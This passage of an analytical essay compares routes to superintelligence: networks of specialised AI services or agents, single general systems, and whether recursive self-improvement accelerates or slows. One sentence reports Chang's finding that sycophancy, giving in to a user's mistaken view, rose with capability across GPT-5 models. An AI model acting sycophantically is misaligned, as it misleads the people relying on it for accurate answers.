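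Drexler also distinguishes learning from competence. People call a child intelligent for learning quickly and an expert intelligent for performing well, and in humans the two go together. An AI system can have competence without learning, because training can produce a competent program that never learns again. The ability to acquire new skills, which many people regard as the core of general intelligence, then becomes one more service, that of developing new services. Drexler calls the whole collection, including this service, comprehensive AI services.

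The conclusion follows if the premises hold, but the first is very strong. "All human tasks" includes deciding which research questions are worth asking, and Drexler adopts the premise as a hypothesis about advanced AI without arguing for it. The argument also doesn't give a rate of progress. Fully automated research could still be slow if each discovery required more work than the last.

It is also unclear how specialised the services would be. Drexler's main example is translation, and he thinks a superhuman translator could benefit from deep knowledge of psychology, history, geophysics and chemistry. Such a system is specialised in that it only translates. But developers who could train it would probably be close to training a general system, which is one of his critics' objections.

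### How a task finds its service

A collection of services is useful only if each request reaches the right one. Drexler suggests picturing tasks as points in a space where similar tasks lie close together. Each service covers a region of the space, like a tile, and a broad service has a large tile. Neural networks already represent images, sentences and products as lists of numbers, or vectors, with this property, so a program could do the same for tasks and services. If $q$ is the vector for a request and $k_s$ is the vector for service $s$, the program picks the service whose vector points most nearly in the same direction:

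$$s^* = \arg\max_s \frac{q \cdot k_s}{\lVert q \rVert \, \lVert k_s \rVert}$$

The collection of services doesn't have to cover every task in advance, because some of its services can train new ones. Suppose the request is to label objects in photographs of Mars, and the nearest service labels objects in photographs of deserts. If the match is close enough, the desert service does the job. If it isn't, the request goes to a service that trains a new one, perhaps by adapting the desert service. This takes more time and data, but the new service can then handle later requests of the same kind. Drexler places AI research services behind the training services. They take even more time and resources, but can look for entirely new methods.

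Parts of this mechanism exist. The Chinese retailer Alibaba uses a nearest-neighbour search of this kind to recommend products from a catalogue of billions. Drexler also describes a translation network in which a managing component sends each fragment of a sentence to a few of several thousand small "expert" networks. The experts all started with the same design and specialised in different features of language during training.

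In both examples, one lookup can settle the request. A request to find a treatment for a disease does not lie near any single service, so a program has to break it into smaller tasks first. Drexler argued in 2015 that breaking up tasks is itself a specialty. That is plausible for a single field such as engineering. But a program that could break up tasks in any field would need to understand something about all of them, so it would be hard to call narrow.

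### Patchwork AGI

In *Distributional AGI Safety*, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025), all at Google DeepMind, apply the idea to the AI agents that companies now sell. An agent here is a language model with tools and memory that takes a series of actions towards a goal. The researchers think AGI may first appear as a patchwork network of agents that together can do whatever people routinely do, although no single agent can. An agent that lacks a skill passes the task to one that has it. If no agent has it, the network breaks up the task, restates it or has several agents work on it together.

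Their example is a financial report on a company:

- Agent A, the orchestrator, divides up the work.
- Agent B searches for market news and the company's official filings.
- Agent C, which specialises in reading documents, extracts figures such as revenue and net income from the filings.
- Agent D writes and runs code to analyse the trends.
- Agent A combines the results into a summary.

The network can produce a financial analysis although, by assumption, none of its members can. The example is weaker than it looks because the agents differ mostly in their tools, and a developer could give the search engine, the document reader and the code interpreter to one agent. Agent A also has to identify what a financial analysis requires and recognise a good one, which is a large part of the skill of producing one.

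Scaffolds give a better reason to expect specialisation. A scaffold is the code, prompts and tools that turn a model into an agent. One built for legal work includes legal knowledge and makes the agent reason in the order that lawyers expect, which helps with legal tasks but may make the agent worse at others. Two agents built on the same model can therefore have different strengths.

The hypothesis also depends on single models having gaps for other agents to fill. Tomašev and colleagues observe that models which reason at doctoral level on hard problems still make embarrassing mistakes on easy ones, and that most models could not manage software tasks that take a person more than about three hours. METR, an organisation that measures AI capabilities, later reported in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (2026) that an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview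 could complete tasks that take a person at least 16 hours about half the time. The uneven mistakes may persist, but agents no longer need to form a network to complete tasks of a few hours.

### Why specialists might stay in business

Tomašev and colleagues argue that the most capable models cost too much for most tasks. A firm that wants to sort invoices will buy a cheaper model that is good enough, rather than one that can also do physics. This demand supports many specialised agents, and progress then comes from better ways of assigning work to them as well as from better models. Custom models may remain slightly cheaper than the best general models even if the price of general models falls sharply.

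Passing work to a specialist has costs of its own, however. Someone or something has to find it, explain the task and check the result. Write $c_g$ for the price of having a general model do a task, $c_s$ for the specialist's price and $t$ for these transaction costs. The specialist is the better buy only if

$$c_s + t < c_g$$

Suppose the general model costs \$1.00, the specialist \$0.20 and the transaction \$0.10. The specialist is much cheaper, at \$0.30 in total. Genewein and colleagues estimate that the computing cost of a fixed AI workload will fall at least fourfold a year. After two years at that rate, the general model costs about \$0.06 and the specialist about \$0.01. If the transaction still costs \$0.10, the general model is cheaper. The specialist stays cheaper only if transaction costs fall about as fast as computing costs.

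This is why Tomašev and colleagues emphasise communication protocols, the shared formats programs use to exchange requests and results. Anthropic's Model Context Protocol, published in 2024, gives models a standard way to use outside tools and data. Google's Agent2Agent protocol lets agents from different developers find and instruct one another. Tomašev and colleagues think the spread of such standards may matter as much for general capability as the agents' own skills. If connecting agents remains expensive, the network will stay sparse. Firms may also take years to reorganise around agents, as they did with electricity, and their measured productivity may fall before it rises.

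The economic argument is a reason to think many specialists might exist, but low prices don't make a network more capable than its best member. The network can be more capable only if the specialists are better at their tasks than any general model, or combine in a way that produces new abilities.

### How it could happen without a designer

Drexler's services develop through deliberate research. Tomašev and colleagues worry more about a patchwork that nobody plans, since a developer who set out to build one could at least add safeguards while building it. Companies might build agents for their own customers and connect them to common protocols so that other companies' agents can hire them. Directories of agents and tools would then appear, and an agent that lacked a skill could find it there and buy it, much as a manufacturer buys parts. Each company would improve only its own product, but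 the range of tasks that the network could complete would keep growing.

A simple calculation suggests why this growth could seem sudden. Suppose that a typical complex task needs five skills, and that each is independently available somewhere in the network with probability $q$. The network can then complete a fraction $q^5$ of such tasks. With 80 per cent of the skills it completes about a third of them, and with 99 per cent it completes about 95 per cent. About two thirds of the total improvement comes from adding the last fifth of the skills. The calculation assumes that agents always find each other and never make mistakes, so real networks would do worse.

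Tomašev and colleagues describe another way the change could be abrupt. If the necessary skills already exist but agents assign work badly, a new orchestrator that is better at dividing tasks and choosing agents could raise the capability of the whole network at once. A person or an automated process might introduce it. They also think a patchwork could form without a central orchestrator, through agents that trade directly with one another. In either case, people might not notice the change at first.

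An agent collective could hire human experts for narrow tasks, or people for physical work, while it sets the goals and coordinates the effort. Tomašev and colleagues would count this as a patchwork AGI in a weaker sense. They admit that human participation can make the idea trivial, because a group that includes people can already do whatever people can do. They care about how narrow the human tasks are and who sets the objectives.

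This account does not explain how the network would exceed human level. To become superintelligent, it would have to fill its gaps with specialists far better than people. Such specialists exist in a few fields, as AlphaGo and AlphaFold show, but those fields have a clear score or a large body of reliable data.

### Would a collection of experts count as intelligent?

Some researchers would deny that such a collection is intelligent, however many tasks it could do. David Krakauer, John Krakauer and Melanie Mitchell argued in 2025 that intelligence means doing "more with less", as when a physicist uses one inverse square law for gravity, light and sound. They contrasted this with a vast assembly of calculators, each solving its own kind of problem.

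Kilov (2026) replies in *Emergence is Overrated* that most human intelligence fails their test. He cites an experiment by Mary Gick and Keith Holyoak in which people had to work out how to destroy a stomach tumour with rays without harming healthy tissue. The answer is to aim several weak rays from different directions so that they meet at the tumour. Participants had already read about a general who captured a fortress by splitting his army into small groups that converged on it. When the researchers embedded the story in a memory task and gave no hint, only 3 of 15 participants found the solution. In another experiment, they told participants to use the story, and everyone solved the problem.

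Experts are similarly limited outside the kinds of problems they know. Neurologists do poorly on heart cases. Radiologists are no better than other people at finding Waldo in *Where's Waldo?* pictures, and chess masters lose most of their memory advantage when the pieces are placed at random. When researchers changed the rules of bridge, the strongest players had the most trouble adapting. Kilov concludes that expertise is mostly a huge stock of specific patterns, and looks flexible only because the stock is so large. If such a stock counts as intelligence in people, then a system of millions of specialised modules, which he calls an archipelago of experts, could count as general intelligence too.

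This is a good reply to anyone who would exclude the cooperative route by definition, but it is much weaker as evidence that the route would work. A neurologist who does badly on heart cases can retrain as a cardiologist, whereas a fixed module can't. A system of such modules would therefore still need something like Drexler's service for developing services. Kilov also accepts that scientists sometimes carry a principle from one field to another. Such cases may be rare, but they include some of the discoveries that a superintelligence would have to surpass.

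In the tumour experiment, most participants who read the story had the solution in memory but didn't realise that it applied. A collection of specialised systems could fail in the same way unless some part of it recognised that a military problem and a medical one have the same structure. An orchestrator that could recognise such similarities might add far more than one that only forwarded requests.

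Kilov's argument doesn't favour networks over single models either, because he thinks large language models are already assemblages of specialised patterns. If so, an archipelago could exist inside one system.

### A mathematical argument for dividing the work

Liao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, try to prove that a system of specialists learns better than a single model. They begin with what they call the Average Trap. Suppose there are $K$ tasks, and task $k$ makes up a share $\alpha_k$ of the total. A model's behaviour depends on its parameters $\theta$, the numbers that training adjusts, and each task has its own best setting $\theta_k^*$. A single model has to use one setting for everything. Its average error, or loss, is then approximately

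$$\sum_k \alpha_k L_k(\theta_k^*) + \sum_k \frac{\alpha_k}{2}\,\lVert \theta_{\text{mono}} - \theta_k^* \rVert^2_{H_k}$$

The first sum is the loss that perfect specialists would have. The second is the extra loss from using one setting for every task, which grows with the distance between the shared setting and each task's own best setting. The matrix $H_k$ measures how sharply the loss on task $k$ rises as the setting moves away from that task's best.

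A case with one parameter and two equally common tasks shows the effect. Let the losses be $\tfrac12\theta^2$ and $\tfrac92(\theta-1)^2$, which are lowest at $\theta = 0$ and $\theta = 1$. Two specialists, one for each task, would have no loss. A single model handling both tasks does best at $\theta = 0.9$, where its losses are 0.405 and 0.045. It does better on the second task because that task's loss rises faster with error.

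Their next step compares how fast the systems learn from $N$ training examples. They assume that real data look complicated because they mix several simple tasks. The full data may vary in $D$ ways, but the data for any one task vary in at most $d$ ways, where $d$ is much smaller. With an ideal router that sends each input to the right specialist, and ignoring constants, the errors are roughly

$$E_{\text{single}} \approx N^{-1/D}, \qquad E_{\text{routed}} \approx K N^{-1/d}$$

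If $D = 20$, $d = 4$ and $K = 10$, then with 10,000 examples the formulas give an error of 0.63 for the single model and 1.0 for the specialists combined, which is the sum of ten errors of 0.1 each. The single model's error equals the specialists' combined error at 100,000 examples. With 100 million, the single model's error is 0.40 and the specialists' combined error is 0.10. Liao and colleagues extend the analysis from routing to networks in which agents pass results to one another, and conclude that systems of agents are a necessary part of the path to AGI.

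The mathematics depends on assumptions that favour the specialists. The Average Trap requires the tasks' best settings to conflict, but they may not in a large network, which can recognise which task an input belongs to and use different parts of itself for each task. The $K$ specialists together also have $K$ times as many parameters as the single model, so this isn't a comparison at matched compute. The comparison of learning rates assumes that the single model learns as if its data filled all $D$ dimensions. But the single model sees the same data as the specialists, so it could also benefit from the data's simpler structure if its learning method discovered it. Finally, the mathematics assumes a perfect router, although deciding which expert a problem needs is often difficult.

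Even allowing for these points, the argument supports dividing a problem into simpler ones when the problem really is a mixture of them. It doesn't show that the parts have to be separate systems. A mixture-of-experts model, such as the translation network Drexler describes, has a router and specialists inside a single model.

### Specialisation that pays for more specialisation

The arguments so far concern what a group can do at a given size. Genewein and colleagues describe a way for a group to keep improving, which they call cooperative recursive self-improvement. In their account, agents specialise and so do the same work with fewer resources. The group uses the freed resources to add more agents, and a larger group can support specialties that a smaller one couldn't. Those specialties free up further resources. They distinguish this process from improvement through better code and designs,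 and from improvement through accumulated data such as proofs, papers and software tools.

Their human comparison is Einstein, who had time to work out general relativity because other people did other specialised work. He could not have done it if he had also had to farm or hunt for his food, even with all the scientific writings of his time.

How far this could go depends on whether the savings shrink from one round of specialisation to the next. If a round reduces the resources needed for the group's work by a fraction $s$, and the group puts everything it saves back into its work, its capacity grows by a factor of $1/(1-s)$. Savings of 10 per cent in every round would double its capacity in about seven rounds, and the growth would continue. If the savings started at 10 per cent and halved each round, its capacity would never rise more than about 23 per cent above its starting level. Genewein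 and colleagues offer no estimate of $s$. A group could also do far more work of the same kind without being able to solve harder problems, so extra capacity would not necessarily make it a superintelligence.

They acknowledge that the specialisation in today's groups of agents is often superficial. A developer takes one general model and gives each copy a different prompt or background material. Such groups often get their efficiency from working in parallel rather than from any real division of skills. This weakens the evidence for the cooperative route, because such a group is closer to one general system running many times than to a set of specialists that need one another.

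The patchwork hypothesis involves a tension between coordination and specialisation. Tomašev and colleagues count it as an advantage that AI agents may be copies of one base model, because this makes it easier for them to share aims and coordinate. But the more alike the agents are, the fewer complementary skills they have to combine. Genewein and colleagues see arguments both for and against a major role for specialisation in future, and they leave open how much more intelligent than its members a group of near-identical language models can become.

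## The case that a single general system gets there first

Even if specialised systems could together become a superintelligence, a single general system might get there sooner. Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, and Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI theorist at the non-profit Machine Intelligence Research Institute in California, began a long argument about this in late 2008 on *Overcoming Bias*, a blog they then shared. They continued it in person in June 2011 at Jane Street, a New York trading firm.

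Yudkowsky expected what both men called "foom", in which a small team would add a few new insights to the published research and build an AI that could reprogram itself. Within weeks or even hours, that AI would far exceed everything else in the world. Hanson agreed that machines would eventually do most mental work and that growth could become much faster, but he doubted that this growth would happen inside one system. He expected many systems to improve together, each borrowing from the others, as firms do in an economy.

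### Tools that improve tools

Hanson asked readers to imagine a company called UberTool, which uses its tools to improve its tools until it can take over most industries. The nearest real case he knew was Douglas Engelbart, who in 1962 proposed using computers to build a rapidly improving set of tools. By 1968 Engelbart's team could demonstrate the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing. Engelbart understood what to build years before almost anyone else, but he lost most of his funding in the early 1970s, and his tools never made his team radically more productive, even at making tools. Hanson attributed this to the thousands of small insights a good tool takes, which usually come from a large community of makers and users.

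Yudkowsky replied that Engelbart's feedback loop was too weak, because a mouse doesn't change its user's brain. He compared it to running an optimising compiler, a program that makes other programs run faster, on its own code. If the first pass makes the compiler 20 per cent faster, and the time saved lets each later pass add a fifth as much improvement as the one before, the total gain goes from 20 to 24 to 24.8 per cent and never passes 25. He thought an AI that redesigned its own memory or reasoning would be different, because it would use the improved parts to look for the next improvement.

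### A car or a city

The disagreement depends on how many insights intelligence requires. At Jane Street, Yudkowsky guessed that about ten major ones were missing, and certainly not a thousand. The human brain is only about three times the size expected for a primate as large as us, and building it doesn't seem to take a thousand times as many genes as building a chimpanzee's. He thought of intelligence as a machine that, like a car, works once the design is right.

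Hanson compared a mind to New York. The city's value lies in thousands of particular people and businesses rather than any one thing, so a better-planned city in the desert would attract few residents. He saw a mind as a similarly huge collection of facts, routines and strategies. He argued that a better overall design would help, but not enough for a newcomer to overtake the rest of the world.

Hanson's evidence came from the history of innovation, where most of the value comes from many small improvements. AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson* records a related point: no academic field advances in large lumps, judging by how often researchers cite each paper. Farming and industry each raised the world's growth rate enormously, but the pioneers didn't take everything, because others could copy them. The arrival of humans was much more one-sided, which Hanson attributed to culture.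 Chimpanzees could neither copy that culture nor usefully trade with humans.

Yudkowsky thought the rise of humans was the right precedent because AI, unlike farming, would change the mind itself. Statistics about inventions made by unchanged human brains can't refute that, but they do put the burden of proof on him. He admitted that his figure of ten was more an impression from reading cognitive science than something he could quantify. The Jane Street audience favoured him 45 to 40 at the start and Hanson 33 to 32 at the end, when many more people were undecided.

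In *What are reasonable AI fears* (2023), Hanson breaks the scenario into three parts and observes that each is rare: very lumpy advances, technologies that improve abilities broadly, and powerful technologies that one project keeps secret for long. One reader objected that the first two may go together, since an ability to self-improve could cause a sudden advance. If so, the combination is less improbable than it would be if the three were independent.

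### Two readings of EURISKO

Both men appealed to EURISKO, the rule-based program that modified its own heuristics and then stalled. Yudkowsky thought it might still be the most sophisticated self-improving AI ever built. He thought it stalled because it lacked insight, meaning knowledge of how the space of possible heuristics is laid out, which lets a search skip most of that space. EURISKO changed its rules blindly or by simple procedures. On this reading, a program needs a certain level of ability to sustain self-improvement, and EURISKO's failure is weak evidence about what would happen above that level.

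Hanson preferred Lenat's own conclusion, that EURISKO learned slowly because it knew so little. He argued that anyone who thought Lenat had built the best AI system should take seriously what Lenat learned from it, and he defended Cyc, the hand-built store of common knowledge that Lenat made next. Yudkowsky thought Cyc's knowledge was mostly fake. As a test, he proposed replacing every English name in a program with a meaningless label. A chess program would play as well as before, but Cyc would have only relations among labels. Hanson answered that a person whose every word was replaced at random couldn't hold a conversation either. That is true, but the person could still find the kitchen, because human concepts, unlike Cyc's, connect to sight and action as well as to words.

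EURISKO can't settle the dispute, because it was short of both insight and knowledge, and either shortage could explain why it stalled. Lenat and Brown concluded that it stalled because its edits no longer suited its representation, which doesn't fit either explanation neatly.

### Can AI systems trade what they know?

Hanson's economy of AI systems requires them to share what they learn. Yudkowsky thought this was harder than it sounds. If two systems of different design both learn to recognise apples, each stores the concept in a form the other can't use, so relearning it from examples is easier than importing it. He compared AI projects to species, whose members share genes only with each other. Hanson replied that researchers ignored compatibility because they wanted to publish original designs, whereas commercial developers work hard to match standards and reuse one another's work.

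As Hanson expected, developers now download pretrained models, adapt them, and connect agents through common protocols. But Yudkowsky's barrier partly remains. Agents built on different models usually exchange text, and a model generally can't read another's internal representations. Networks of specialised systems can therefore share conclusions much more easily than the understanding behind them.

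Deep learning, the training of large neural networks on large amounts of data, upset both Hanson's and Yudkowsky's expectations. A commenter on *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM* argues that it shouldn't have worked on Hanson's model, because he expected each skill to need its own engineering. In fact, one training method produced ability in law, programming and chemistry together. But language models got much of that ability from an enormous amount of human writing, which fits Hanson's claim that an AI would have to inherit most of its content from people. In 2008 Yudkowsky had ridiculed the hope of reaching AI by running neural networks on a big enough computer, but large companies went on to build language models with huge computing resources. He has since acknowledged that deep learning generalised faster and earlier than his earlier arguments implied.

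The debate combined two claims, that the first superintelligence will be general and that one project will leave everyone else behind. Only the first has to be true for a general system to beat a network of specialists, and language models are better evidence for it than for the second. Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, disputed the second claim in his *3rd discussion* with Yudkowsky. He argued that recursive self-improvement is a powerful abstraction that gets much messier in the real world, and that Yudkowsky was therefore wrong to predict a jump from low levels to high ones with little time to learn and prepare.

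### Problems that fall between specialities

Like an expert system, a collection of specialists can fail on problems its builders didn't anticipate. *CYC* (Lenat, Prakash and Shepherd, 1985) described the same brittleness in large software generally. A new problem may also need two specialities at once. 100 specialities form 4,950 pairs and 161,700 groups of three, so nobody can prepare a specialist for every combination. A general system has all its knowledge in one place and may connect two fields without anyone having planned it.

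Drexler replies that a service that develops new services would train a specialist for such a problem. This works if the problem comes with enough data and a clear measure of success. It works less well for a problem that arises once, such as an unfamiliar disease outbreak, because the specialist would need training examples that don't yet exist. The service that develops it could make up for this only if it were good at learning from very little data, which is much of what people mean by general intelligence.

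### What gets lost when a task is divided

Even if a group of specialised systems has every skill a problem requires, something still has to divide the work, and each part depends on decisions made in the others. Walden Yan of Cognition, a company that makes coding agents, gives an example in *Don't Build Multi-Agents* (2025). An orchestrator asks two agents to build a copy of *Flappy Bird*, a simple mobile game. One makes a background in the style of *Super Mario*, and the other makes a bird that looks and moves wrongly for the game. Each interprets its instructions reasonably, but the pieces don't fit together. A single agent would have made the bird knowing what the background looked like.

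The agents could send each other everything they have done, but then each must read it all, which removes much of the benefit of dividing the work. Experiments with agent teams have measured such losses, which vary greatly by task. Drexler could cite engineering firms, which manage with written specifications because most of what one department knows is irrelevant to the next. His case is strong where the work has clearly separate parts, such as chips and training algorithms, but weaker at the start of a research project, when nobody yet knows what the parts are.

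### The bitter lesson

The computer scientist Richard Sutton argued in *The Bitter Lesson* (2019) that methods that use more computation eventually beat methods that rely on human knowledge of a field. Chess programs won by searching deeply rather than by imitating how masters think. In speech recognition, statistical methods overtook programs that contained knowledge of words and the vocal tract. Building in knowledge helps at first, so researchers keep doing it, but progress later levels off while computing gets cheaper. Sutton therefore recommended general methods of search and learning, which can discover such knowledge without having it built in.

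Sutton's lesson counts against relying on hand-written rules. DENDRAL's makers were right that competence needs a great deal of specific knowledge, but on Sutton's account people are the wrong source for it. The lesson is also awkward for Yudkowsky, because it fits Hanson's 2011 argument that most AI successes come when falling hardware costs let researchers run old methods with more computing power, which leaves less credit for brilliant new designs.

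General methods can produce specialised systems, so their success does not show that general systems beat specialised ones. AlphaGo used general methods of search and learning but could only play Go. Drexler's developers could likewise train every specialised service by Sutton's methods. To rule out such services, one also has to show that training on many tasks makes a system better at each task than training on that task alone.

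Mathematics offers some evidence that a general system can overtake specialised ones. In 2024 Google DeepMind reached silver-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad with two specialised systems, AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2, after people had translated the problems into formal languages. A year later, a version of its general Gemini model reached gold-medal standard working in ordinary language. AlphaFold is different because its accuracy comes from a network designed for proteins and from decades of laboratory measurements, and training on more general text is a poor substitute for either.

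Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, applied similar reasoning in his 2019 summary of Drexler's report. In deep learning, a system trained as a whole has tended to outperform one assembled from separately designed parts. Shah therefore expected a single agent to overtake services eventually, but he expected services to come first because structured approaches work with less computing power. His prediction is about which approach is better in the end, so services could still reach superintelligence before the agent does. Drexler likewise argued that anyone who builds a general agent will do so in a world that already has very capable services.

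### Tools, agents and long jobs

Gwern Branwen, an independent writer on AI, makes an economic argument in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016). A tool gives its user an answer to act on, whereas an agent acts itself. The agent is faster because it doesn't have to wait for a person. Gwern also expects it to become more intelligent, because it can choose which examples to learn from, which experiments to run and how long to spend on each part of a problem. A system that makes these choices well should outperform a passive one even at answering questions.

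This is a strong argument against systems that only give advice, but Drexler's services include agents. He requires that their tasks have limits, and a program can choose its own experiments in chip design without pursuing any aim beyond the chip. He also distinguishes reinforcement learning, which is a training method, from an agent that seeks reward in the world. Only Gwern's point about delays remains, and it applies to handovers between services as well as handovers to people.

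In *Comments on CAIS* (2019), Ngo called Drexler's ideas important but doubted many of his conclusions. His *AGI Safety from First Principles* (2020) considers how an AI could learn to do a chief executive's job. Developers can't train an AI on the job directly, as they would on a game, because each attempt takes years and there are few examples. The AI would have to transfer skills learned on other tasks, and a system that could do so would be general. Drexler thinks organisations needn't automate this job. Competing services could propose and criticise plans, and executives could choose among them, since strategic decisions rarely have to be instant. That is a plausible way to run a company, but the result is a mixed group of people and machines, and it would stop being adequate if the executives could no longer judge the services' plans.

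### The race on ARC-AGI-2

ARC-AGI-2 is a benchmark of coloured-grid puzzles. Each puzzle shows a few grids before and after a transformation, and the solver must work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. Every puzzle has a different rule, so the benchmark tests both Sutton's claim and the claim about unfamiliar problems.

In 2026 the lead changed hands as follows:

| Date | System | Score |
|---|---|---|
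| 3 February | Johan Land's composed system | 72.9% |
| 12 February | Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think | 84.6% |
| July | OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol | 92.5% |

Land, an independent developer, built his program mainly on OpenAI's GPT-5.2. It tried several ways of solving each puzzle and combined the results. According to ARC Prize, which runs the benchmark, it cost about \$39 a puzzle. GPT-5.2 Pro had scored 54.2 per cent without the program, so combining methods brought a large gain. Nine days later, Deep Think beat Land's program by almost 12 points at about \$14 a puzzle.

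Google describes Deep Think as exploring several hypotheses in parallel before it settles on an answer, so Google's product, like Land's scaffold, combined many lines of thought. This makes the result a less clear example of the bitter lesson than it first appears, even though a stronger general model passed Land's hand-built scaffold after a brief lead. Google supplied the combining step with the model, whereas Land added his from outside. GPT-5.6 Sol's score of 92.5 per cent doesn't show whether it followed one line of thought or many.

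The underlying models also differ, which makes the comparison unfair to Land. A fair test would run the same model with and without his program at matched compute. The components of his system were also general models that could each attempt the whole puzzle, not narrow specialists. The results are good evidence that better general models quickly remove the advantage of a particular scaffold, but almost no evidence about Drexler's services, which were not tested.

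### One system or many

The distinction between a single system and a group is therefore less clear than Hanson's and Yudkowsky's arguments required. It depends on whether one counts trained models or the separate streams of work they carry out.

| Arrangement | Trained models | Streams of work | What joins them |
|---|---|---|---|
| One chain of reasoning | One | One | Nothing needed |
| Parallel reasoning | One | Several | A step inside the product |
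| Team of copies | One | Several | A scaffold or orchestrator |
| Drexler's services | Many | Several | Routing between services |

Parallel reasoning and a team of copies differ mainly in who wrote the step that combines the results. When a team consists of copies of one model, its success is also the success of a single general model. Only the first and last arrangements are clearly on opposite sides of the question.

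A single model's reasoning may resemble a group discussion. Kim, Lai and colleagues argue in *Reasoning Models Generate Societies of Thought* (2026) that models such as DeepSeek-R1, which write out long reasoning before they answer, do better partly because their reasoning works like a debate, raising questions, shifting between points of view and reconciling conflicts between them. When the researchers strengthened an internal feature associated with conversational surprise, a smaller model's accuracy on an arithmetic game roughly doubled, which suggests that the conversational style contributes to the improvement. But the voices aren't separate specialists, because they all come from the same trained network.

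Chang (2026), in *AGI Requires a Coordination Layer on Top of Pattern Repositories*, treats a language model as a store of patterns and thinks the missing part is a layer above it that selects the relevant patterns, checks the reasoning, remembers earlier commitments and manages a debate among agents. A small experiment shows how easily such a layer could use a few lines of context to make a general model specialise, in this case in an invented arithmetic. Given two examples in which a minus sign means addition (7 − 4 = 11 and 5 − 2 = 7), every leading model he tested answered 11 to 8 − 3.

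Chang doubts that training a model to reason for longer will produce this layer. He reports that sycophancy, the tendency to give in to a user's mistaken view, rose with capability across OpenAI's GPT-5 models, reaching 11.4 per cent in GPT-5.1. This result covers one company's earlier models, and later training may have changed it. If Chang is right, the first superintelligence will have one general model underneath many cooperating processes. Each process would specialise through the instructions and memory it receives, so a developer could create a new specialist in seconds without training another model.

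## The case that self-improvement slows before superintelligence

Hanson and Yudkowsky disagreed about where self-improvement would happen, but both thought AI could make growth much faster. Other critics doubt that self-improvement would keep accelerating. They accept that each improvement helps produce the next, but they think improvements also get harder to find, and that this added difficulty outweighs the help. If so, improvement would slow down both in a self-improving expert system and in a network of specialised systems that improve one another.

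### Feedback loops that did not explode

The software engineer Ramez Naam argued in 2010 that self-improving superintelligences already exist, and gave the chipmaker Intel as an example. Intel's engineers design its next chips on computers that use its current ones. Faster computers run more detailed simulations and let the design software take over more of the work. Yet Intel's growth slowed as it got bigger.

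In *When Machines Improve Machines*, Vinding quotes Naam and generalises his point. Vinding argues that the latest tools have always helped to build the next ones, so machines that design machines would continue an old pattern. Even a million times as many programmers would soon have to wait for more hardware and energy. Vinding concludes that asking whether intelligence can explode amounts to asking whether the whole economy can grow explosively.

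Intel is also a real case of the cooperative route, since it combines people with many specialised programs. But its engineers still do much of the work, which limits the gains from better computers. If people did half the work at a fixed speed, infinitely fast computers would only double the pace. In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) accept that better chips have long improved chip design, but they expect AI to take over a growing share of AI research, so each advance speeds up more of the process. Their co-authors include the deep-learning pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, as well as Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI and Jack Clark of Anthropic, whose companies are trying to automate this research.

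François Chollet, the AI researcher who devised the original ARC puzzles, argues that civilisation has long been improving its own intelligence, but that bottlenecks, diminishing returns and counter-reactions have kept its progress roughly linear. He made this argument in a 2017 essay, *The implausibility of intelligence explosion*, whose conclusions Crivello quotes in *Heroes on the Shoulders of Giants*. In *The Singularity is not coming*, Chollet adds that scientific progress has stayed linear even though the number of scientists and engineers has grown exponentially. He expects a self-improving AI to stagnate for the same reason.

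Crivello replies that civilisation's growth has already been exponential. He and Chollet can disagree about this partly because scientific progress has no agreed unit. Chollet rejects patent counts, which he says measure how many people work in a field, but his own claim that progress is linear also needs a measure. In *Are we close to an intelligence explosion?*, Hastings-Woodhouse (2025) answers the related objection that superintelligence would take a whole civilisation's effort. People developed Go over many generations, and a DeepMind program surpassed them after days of playing against itself. However, most of science lacks the perfect evaluation signal that Go provides.

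### When growth speeds up and when it slows

A simple model makes the dispute exact. Let $A$ be the capability of AI systems and $R$ the research effort that goes into improving them. Then

$$\frac{1}{A}\frac{dA}{dt} = k\,R^{\lambda}A^{-\beta}$$

The left side is the growth rate of capability, and $k$ is a constant. The exponent $\lambda$ measures how much extra effort helps, and is below 1 if researchers duplicate one another's work. The exponent $\beta$ measures how quickly improvements get harder to find as capability rises. The economist Charles Jones published a model of this form in 1995, and *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) applies it to AI.

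While people do the research, $R$ grows only as fast as companies can hire. Once AI systems do all of it, better systems also mean more research effort. Suppose that $R$ is proportional to $A$. The growth rate is then proportional to $A^{\lambda-\beta}$, so growth accelerates if $\lambda$ exceeds $\beta$ and slows if it is smaller. Each doubling takes $2^{-(\lambda-\beta)}$ times as long as the one before. If the first doubling takes a year, the results are:

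| $\lambda-\beta$ | Length of each doubling relative to the last | Time for ten doublings (about a thousandfold gain) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.87 | 5.8 years |
| 0 | 1 | 10 years |
| −0.2 | 1.15 | 20 years |
| −1 | 2 | about 1,000 years |

At 0.2, the doublings get shorter so quickly that infinitely many would fit into 7.7 years. Nothing real can grow without limit, so the model must eventually fail, but growth could become very fast before then.

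At −0.2, growth keeps slowing, but capability still rises a thousandfold in 20 years, so a slowdown alone is not enough to prevent superintelligence. Progress would stall before superintelligence only if $\lambda$ were far below $\beta$, or if capability had a ceiling that the model leaves out.

Some forms of diminishing returns would be that severe. If intelligence improves at a rate proportional to its own logarithm, a case described in a post from CITP, Princeton University's centre for information technology policy, then intelligence after time $T$ grows like $T \log T$. That is barely faster than a straight line and close to the last row of the table. According to the post, it is very plausible that designing machines has diminishing returns like those in computer chess, but nobody knows.

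### Ideas that get harder to find

The philosopher David Thorstad compares research to fishing in a deep pond. The first fish are easy to catch because they live in shallow water and bite readily. The remaining fish are deeper and warier, so each catch takes longer. Thorstad (2024) argues in *Against the singularity hypothesis* that nearly all research eventually gets harder in the same way.

His main evidence comes from the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues, who studied how much research it takes to keep progress going. The number of transistors on a chip doubled about every two years between 1971 and 2014, but research productivity in semiconductors fell eighteenfold, so the industry needed about eighteen times the effort to keep that pace. Drug research shows a similar decline. A billion dollars of inflation-adjusted research spending produced over forty approved drugs in the 1950s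 but less than one by the 2000s.

AI systems doing research would have some advantages over human researchers, such as remembering far more of what others have found. Thorstad accepts this but replies that the difficulty lies in the problem rather than in whoever works on it. Better researchers would still make the easier discoveries first and be left with the harder ones.

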